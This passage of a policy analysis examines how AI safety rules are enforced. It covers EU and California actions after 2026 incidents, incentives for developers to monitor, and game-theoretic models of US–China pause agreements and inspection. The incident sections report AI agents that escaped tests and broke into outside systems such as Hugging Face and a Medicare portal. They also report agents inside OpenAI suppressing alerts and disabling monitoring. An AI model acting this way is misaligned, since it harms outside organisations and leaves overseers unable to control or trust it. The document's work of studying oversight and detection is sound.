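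Italy set one encouraging precedent in March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it made changes. But ChatGPT was then four months old and few businesses depended on it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for the AI rules, has said publicly that companies shouldn't market a system they themselves call very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also sees a clear danger that competitive pressure leads companies to release products they haven't tested enough.

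Closing the market is even less effective against models that a developer uses only internally. A company can lose all its European sales and still use an unreleased model to build the next one. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, lost market income barely affected a developer's choice, which suggests that a company close to winning would accept the loss.

### The first enforcement actions

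The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. In some requests, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

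On November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from their tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that the Commission could still open investigations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the matter as a test of enforcement, but by early December the Commission had announced no fines or model restrictions.

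California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

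Both governments acted slowly by the standards of a race. The Commission sent its specific questions 116 days after the attack ended on July 13, and California sued after 126 days. If the response window were three months, both would have acted too late.

The lawsuit's two claims rest on California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of those cases each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement separately, but these penalties alone are unlikely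 to threaten OpenAI.

The other remedies could matter much more. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from unlawful conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court order could directly require specific safety measures, such as a ban on certain tests on machines that can reach the internet, which would protect the public even if OpenAI never paid a large fine.

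Bonta's lawsuit is also some evidence that a government will act against a company it benefits from. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The evidence is limited because a lawsuit costs the state much less than closing one of the companies' main businesses would.

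### The dispute over SB 53

Nine months before the lawsuit, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The Midas Project said that at that rating the framework required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

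OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required these safeguards only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently over long periods. According to the company's tests and its internal safety group, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in a report published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

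The allegation remains unproven, and nothing public has settled whose reading of the framework is correct. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a framework that the developer wrote, because OpenAI also interpreted the text and chose the tests that determined whether the safeguards applied. Two honest inspectors could have reached different verdicts, because the framework named a capability that nobody could measure reliably.

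After the attack on Hugging Face, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to meet OpenAI's own definition of "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards to be in place before development continues. But if OpenAI decides when a model has reached that level, it also decides when the requirement takes effect.

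Johnston pointed out that SB 53 only requires a developer to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it, and lets the developer change the plan when necessary. The law therefore prohibits a developer from secretly ignoring its framework, but a developer that finds its framework too burdensome in a race can openly replace it with a weaker one before the next release.

### Promises without penalties

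Voluntary pledges have a longer record than the laws. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models and protecting the weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

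These scores measure how much outsiders could confirm, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. A low score is strong evidence that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company kept its promises, but only weak evidence that it broke them. A competitor deciding whether to spend money on its own security would have learned little from the other companies' promises.

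In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR counted twelve with a published framework by the end of 2025. Publishing a document is the easiest part of the promise to check and one of the easiest to keep. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits in their frameworks. That part is much harder to check, and keeping it could make a company fall behind its competitors.

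Anthropic removed its pause pledge in February 2026, which shows that developers can drop the commitments that are hardest to keep. The company argued that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. This argument has some merit, because a safe developer gets the worst result in a race when its rival is unsafe.

Critics can reply that the pledge mattered only in the situation in which Anthropic gave it up, since a company gives up nothing by promising to pause while its protections are adequate or its competitors are far behind. The footnote that Williams and Freund pointed out in the old policy supports the milder reading that the commitment had always been weaker than it looked. Either way, competitors and the public could not make Anthropic keep its pledge, and the company faced no penalty for withdrawing it.

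Anthropic announced the change, which was better than keeping the pledge on paper and ignoring it, because rivals and regulators at least knew the company's actual policy. SB 53 rewards this kind of honesty, since it punishes a company for violating its current framework but not for changing it. To prevent such changes, a law would have to set minimum requirements for every framework.

### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

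In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into outside organizations' systems during tests. These incidents are rare evidence of how quickly a developer notices that its own precautions have failed.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 21, publicly | 8 days after it ended |
| OpenAI's agents and Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | September 10, to the government | 84 days |
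| Anthropic's models and three organizations | During tests dating back to April | July 30, publicly | Up to about four months |

OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20, a week after the attack had ended, according to its technical report. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face informed it. The agents had been out of control for longer than the attack lasted. The incident was already under way on July 9, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, so OpenAI took at least 11 days to discover it.

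The Medicare portal belongs to Australia's public health insurance system. Eighty-four days passed before OpenAI told the government about the breach, which would have used up almost all of a three-month response window. The dates do not show how much of this time OpenAI spent unaware of the breach and how much it spent deciding what to report. A regulator needs to separate the two, because better monitoring shortens only the time to discovery, while a reporting deadline shortens only the time a company takes to report after that.

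Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic disclosed its cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Cases at Google and Meta also became known after the attack on Hugging Face, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. One victim's discovery seems to have done more to expose these incidents than the companies' routine monitoring had. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its later review of its models' activity had also found agents interacting in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

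These delays probably make detection look better than it is, because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found. They also involve a kind of failure that harms someone outside the developer. Hugging Face had its own security staff and a strong reason to investigate. Outsiders are much less likely to notice that a developer skipped a safety test or let staff approve an agent's actions without reading them.

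### What developers have to report

A developer that discovers an incident may not have to report it. The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI systems and mostly had physical harm in mind. The closest category for the attack on Hugging Face is serious harm to property, which probably covers only physical objects. According to LawAI, the Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but don't bind companies or courts.

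OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had filed reports but said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press.

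It is also unclear how far the AI Act covers unreleased models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to sell. LawAI argues that the duty to report probably arose because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part. An incident involving only internal models might therefore go unreported. A Commission official has interpreted the Act more broadly, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this interpretation could lead to the first court battles over the law.

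SB 53 covers even less. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or, in one case, at least $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An escaped agent's break-in at another company may therefore not be reportable, which may help explain why Bonta relied on older laws in November. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

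LawAI recommends that California require reports of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers would then not have to judge how much the risk of catastrophe had grown. LawAI would also extend the reporting duty to every model a frontier developer builds, since better algorithms will soon let developers build dangerous models below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

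### When a developer does not know its own setting

The deterrence condition assumes that a developer chooses between safe and unsafe and knows which it has chosen. The incidents show that a developer may not know, a difficulty that most of the theory ignores. OpenAI's managers may have believed that their test environment was sealed, but the company was in fact operating unsafely. In October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. A developer can't reliably tell whether it is operating safely when the system it is monitoring can interfere with the monitoring.

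A developer can make a false declaration without lying if none of its employees knows about the violation. Employees also can't reveal a violation they don't know about, which weakens the checks that rely on people and makes checks from outside the system more important. For example, a data center operator's record of network traffic is useful if the agents can't alter it.

The laws also differ on whether ignorance is an excuse. EU fines cover negligence as well as intent, so the Commission could punish a developer that should have known about a violation. SB 53 is more lenient toward honest mistakes because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It is unclear how American computer crime law applies when a company's AI agents break into systems without instructions, because courts would first have to decide what the company intended. LawAI suggests that Congress extend the law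 to developers that recklessly allow such break-ins.

Even without such an excuse, a developer may prefer not to monitor its agents. Suppose outsiders discover one incident in five and the sanction is 5. A developer that doesn't monitor expects to lose 1 per incident. If it spends 0.1 per incident on monitoring, discovers every incident and has to report it, it loses 5.1 per incident.

Regulators can change this in two ways. If they reduce the sanction to 0.5 for promptly reported incidents, monitoring and reporting cost a developer 0.6, less than the 1 it expects to lose by not looking. LawAI proposes something similar, modeled on aviation, where reporting protects people from punishment. However, leniency also weakens deterrence. Regulators can instead raise the sanction for incidents that a developer failed to notice. If it is 30, not looking costs 6 on average, so monitoring is cheaper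 even at the full sanction of 5. A statutory cap such as SB 53's would leave little room for such an increase.

LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A drafter could make this duty measurable with unannounced drills, in which an evaluator runs a harmless program that tries to leave the test environment and records how long the developer takes to notice. The law could set a maximum detection time and a minimum detection rate. If a developer noticed all 20 attempts, an inspector could be 95 percent confident that the developer would miss no more than about 14 percent of similar ones. The drills would be weaker evidence of whether the developer could detect a capable agent that was trying to hide.

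## When rival states will accept monitoring, and for how long

A court can order a company to admit inspectors, but nobody can order the United States or China to do so. Each government will accept monitoring only if it expects to gain more from an agreement than it loses by letting a rival inspect it. Research on arms control suggests that this condition is rarely met, and in a 2026 model of an AI pause, even a workable agreement may last less than two years.

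### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

In 2016 countries spent about 2.2 percent of world output on their militaries. Two rivals could save money and keep the same balance of power by cutting their forces together, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries refuse inspections because of what inspectors would learn beyond whether the country is complying. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a country can show that it is complying by letting the other side in.

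In one model of arms control, one country may arm and the other may monitor it. Inspectors need enough access that a country tempted to arm expects to be caught, but not so much that the inspecting country gains a large military advantage. For example, someone who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. If any access that would reveal cheating also exposes too much, the two countries can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

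After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors had to establish that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq wasn't hiding weapons, and that Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned in its attempts to organize his overthrow. The inspectors therefore never saw enough to reassure other governments, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as proof of a violation, but the Iraq case suggests that a state may refuse inspections even when it isn't hiding weapons.

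Inspectors in an AI data center might see trade secrets, such as how a new model was trained. Someone who learns this can copy the model, so an inspection could give a rival the capability that the agreement is meant to hold back. Even an inspector who only counts chips learns where a country keeps its computing power and how the site gets its electricity, which would help an attacker.

Coe and Vaynman's argument also helps explain which limits rivals accept. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. The closest AI equivalent would be a limit on the largest data centers, since satellites can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. Limits on smaller sites would require inspectors on the ground.

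### Separating the signal from the secret

How much a country must reveal to prove its compliance depends on how inspectors work. Shavit's digital fingerprints and sealed computing cluster are meant to reveal little beyond whether a site has broken the rule.

These checks only partly exist. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tested a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but they were cooperating. Today's chips are probably not secure enough against a state that wants to cheat. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes remote attestation (chips proving from a distance what they are running) as being at an early stage. It would therefore begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and it lists leaks of sensitive information among its risks.

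Even with better cryptography, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. MIRI's draft points out that owners could defeat remote checks at unknown sites, for example by never installing the required firmware. Because a known location makes a data center easier to attack, privacy-preserving checks can protect trade secrets better than they can protect the data center. A government could keep its military computing at separate, closed sites, but its rival would then have to accept that it cannot inspect some chips.

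### How much detection deters a breakout

Gan models two countries that have agreed to pause the development of more capable AI while continuing safety research. One is six months ahead. Either may break out, which means secretly resuming development. The table shows the payoffs before the cost of monitoring, with the leader's first. The payoff of 3.2 applies only if the other country doesn't respond in time.

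| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan calculates these numbers from simpler ones. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and control over the technology is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one advances and the other doesn't respond, in which case the first takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

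Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Suppose inspectors have a probability p of finding a breakout in time. If they do, the other country resumes development and both get the race payoff of 1.0. If they don't, the country that broke out gets 3.2. The expected payoff from a breakout is therefore 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), or 3.2 − 2.2p. Complying yields 2.5, so it is at least as good as a breakout if p is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. This is the earlier deterrence condition with a gain of 0.7 and a sanction of 2.2.

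A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a country from cheating because, if caught, it loses about three times what it hoped to gain. But this deters only a government that sees the payoffs this way. One that cheats anyway, perhaps because it overestimates its ability to hide, still has a 68 percent chance of success. If both countries valued control at 6 instead of 4, the chance of being caught would have to be 44 percent.

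More monitoring could make countries safer, but only up to a point. Gan measures monitoring by m, the monthly rate at which inspectors would find an ongoing breakout, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, so the response window is 12 months at the start. The earlier timing formula gives an m of 0.032 for a 32 percent chance of finding a breakout within that window. Monitoring at that rate takes away 0.86 of the 1.5 each country gains by avoiding a race.

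Neither country will give up more than the full 1.5, so the monitoring level m can't exceed 0.056. Over 12 months, that level gives at most a 49 percent chance of detecting a violation. Cutting a violator's chance of success to 10 percent would take six times the minimum monitoring, which neither country would accept.

### How long cooperation lasts

A secret project would take the follower 12 months to close the gap if it began at the start of the pause, but less time if it began later. Both countries stop improving their AI during the pause, but they keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. A project that starts later therefore has more computing power and closes the same gap sooner. Inspectors still need only a 32 percent chance of finding it in time, but they have less time to search.

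| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The break-even point comes at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months.

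If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford twice the rate, and a window of 3.45 months is enough. Cooperation then lasts through month 31.8. After that, the time left in the planned 36-month pause is shorter than a violator would need to catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, but they never have one that long, so cooperation never begins.

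Slow decisions also make cooperation end sooner. If the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, cooperation ends at month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and if it needs two months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Cooperation also ends at month 10.9 if computing capacity grows faster, doubling every three months.

The terms of an agreement can also make it last longer. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and in Gan's illustration it lasts until month 25.5. Only growing computing power shortens the window in this model, so a freeze on the number of chips would keep it from shrinking. In practice, better algorithms could still help a secret project.

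Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses up but leaves out the danger, emphasized by Coe and Vaynman, that inspections will expose secrets. Adding this danger shortens the agreement. Cooperation ends around month 12 if the exposed secrets are worth 0.3 to each country, and it never begins if they are worth more than 0.64. Privacy-preserving checks could therefore extend an agreement even if they detected no more violations than ordinary inspections.

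### Why near-equals have less time

In Gan's main example, the follower has much less computing power than the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy. It has to cover the last part of the gap with its own slow research, so closing a six-month lag takes 12 months.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader doesn't depend on copying and closes the same gap in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement with such a follower could never begin at the original price, but it could at half that price, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

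If the countries are equal in capability as well, a secret advance puts the violator ahead immediately, and no amount of monitoring leaves time to prevent that. An agreement then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if the violator needs a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never begins if six months' worth is enough.

A strong leader doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier. The leader has more time to respond to a breakout, but the follower expects less from a race and gains less by cooperating, so it has more reason to break out. If the leader would take 55 percent of control in a race instead of half, cooperation ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9. American export controls on chips may therefore slow a secret Chinese project but also give China less reason to comply.

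### What the dates depend on

Gan calls these inputs illustrative, and nobody has measured the value of control or the burden of monitoring, so the dates are best used to compare agreements. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow while capability stays constant.

Gan's results depend heavily on what counts as winning. He assumes that the follower wins once it passes the paused leader. But in his calibration, a leader that never noticed the follower's breakout and restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts in every field. If only that milestone mattered, breaking out would gain the follower little. Gan also fixes the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If that window shrinks as well, cooperation can end at month 12.4.

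He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Suppose they wrongly accuse a complying country with probability f, and its rival restarts. Complying is then worth 2.5 − 1.5f, and the required p rises to 0.32 + 0.68f. If f is 10 percent, p must be about 39 percent.

Even when all the conditions hold, cooperation is only one possible outcome. If each country expects the other to advance, both still race.

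### Choosing a response to a breach

In Gan's model, a country that discovers a breakout responds by resuming the race. This threat is credible because the country gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, however, a government would do better to wait if it put the risk of catastrophe in a race above 53 percent. In Gan's separate simulation of AI development, that risk is 80 percent when both countries race. The threat to restart then becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation lasts only from then until month 10.4. The threat may therefore be least credible when it comes from the governments with the most reason to pause.

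If a false alarm leads one country to restart, each country loses 1.5, which is everything it gained by cooperating. The restart is also hard to reverse, because the accused country sees its rival advancing and restarts as well, and neither can unlearn what it discovers in the meantime.

MIRI's draft starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Sanctions leave the violator with its lead, so on Gan's payoffs they must reduce its payoff by at least 0.7/p, where p is the chance of detection. If p is 32 percent, that is 2.2, more than two thirds of the value of a successful breakout. But sanctions can still hurt the violator after the response window has closed. The same inspectors have a 54 percent chance of finding an ongoing breakout within two years, so a loss of 1.3 would be enough if a country with a decisive lead in AI still needed its trading partners.

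It is doubtful that the United States and China would impose such sanctions on each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his country wants to reduce its risks from trade with China but doesn't want to separate the two economies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States also has less left to threaten, because it already bars China from buying any Nvidia chip more advanced than the H200, and Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own chips. Sanctions imposed after a false alarm would do less lasting harm than the other responses because governments can lift them, although companies would not recover their lost trade.

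If sanctions fail, the draft would let countries use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. Disabling a data center, by cyberattack or bombing, would fit that description and would take away the violator's benefit without anyone having to race. The threat might be credible against a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power would risk war. A false alarm could start that war even though no violation had occurred.

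The threat of attack also makes monitoring harder to accept because the inspectors' list of sites would double as a list of targets, a fear Coe and Vaynman describe. An agreement could reduce this fear by having the accused government switch off the suspected site while inspectors investigate. That step is reversible and reveals no secrets, but it works only if the government still wants to keep the agreement.

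A country that publishes evidence from its spies may lose the source and miss the next violation. This is a bigger problem for sanctions than for restarting development, because other governments want proof before they join sanctions, while a country can restart its own development without convincing anyone.

Escalating gradually from mild responses to severe ones would limit the harm from false alarms, but it takes time. If diplomacy and sanctions took three months before a restart, cooperation in Gan's main example would end around month 7 instead of month 18.9.

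### The case for expecting cheating

Some people think a rival will cheat on any agreement it signs, and there are good examples of this. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret weapons program for years. The United States concluded in 2014 that Russia had violated a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles. The reward for cheating seems even larger with AI, since a successful violator might gain a lead that nobody could reverse. A government that controls its press and courts can also silence whistleblowers more easily than a democracy, so the more open country is more likely to be caught cheating.

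Gan's results partly support the sceptics. He looks for agreements that hold when each country expects the other to comply. At the minimum level of monitoring, the slightest doubt makes cheating the better choice, because a country that pauses alone gets the worst payoff. More monitoring reduces this danger but costs more. With the payoffs he assumes, the best compromise at the start of a pause is a detection probability of about 36 percent, and a government should then join only if it is at least 72 percent sure that its rival will comply. A sceptic who thinks the chances are even is therefore right to refuse. If monitoring cost half as much, the required confidence would fall to about 49 percent.

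Negotiators of past treaties expected cheating too. Gan cites a 1989 American government assessment of a strategic arms treaty, which separated three questions: what inspectors could observe, whether a given violation would matter militarily, and whether the United States could respond in time. Negotiators could accept that inspectors would miss small violations as long as they would notice a dangerous one early enough to respond.

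The sceptics' own examples also do not show that countries cheat successfully while inspectors are watching. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001, years before the United States accused Russia of violating it.

This answer applies only partly to AI. A few extra missiles did little to change the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads, so a slow response was tolerable. A secret AI project might need only months to take the lead. The treaty record therefore supports an agreement between countries whose secret projects would have to be large or slow, but gives much weaker support for one between two countries nearly equal in AI.

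### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

On September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to create a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both points the next day but called the talks an AI dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had already led a first round in September and that the governments scheduled the next for November 27.

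In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange could matter later, because an agreement limiting what models can do needs tests both sides accept.

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from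 the talks contains this promise. Outsiders would also have no way to check whether either country kept it, because the evidence lies inside each country's military command.

None of the announced measures limits AI development or lets either country inspect the other. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the two leaders met, his administration tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and China objected. Analysts quoted by CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect these curbs to test the relationship. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can now achieve. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says China is close enough behind to believe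 it can catch up.

The incident channel is the part most likely to help with enforcement. If one country detected suspicious activity, the other could explain it before anyone restarted a race, so false alarms would do less harm. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about such a breach, so a channel that depends on company reports could be too slow for a response window of a few months.

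Triolo also thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning would have to reveal something about how an AI system failed, and a rival could learn from that. Even this modest form of monitoring therefore faces the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
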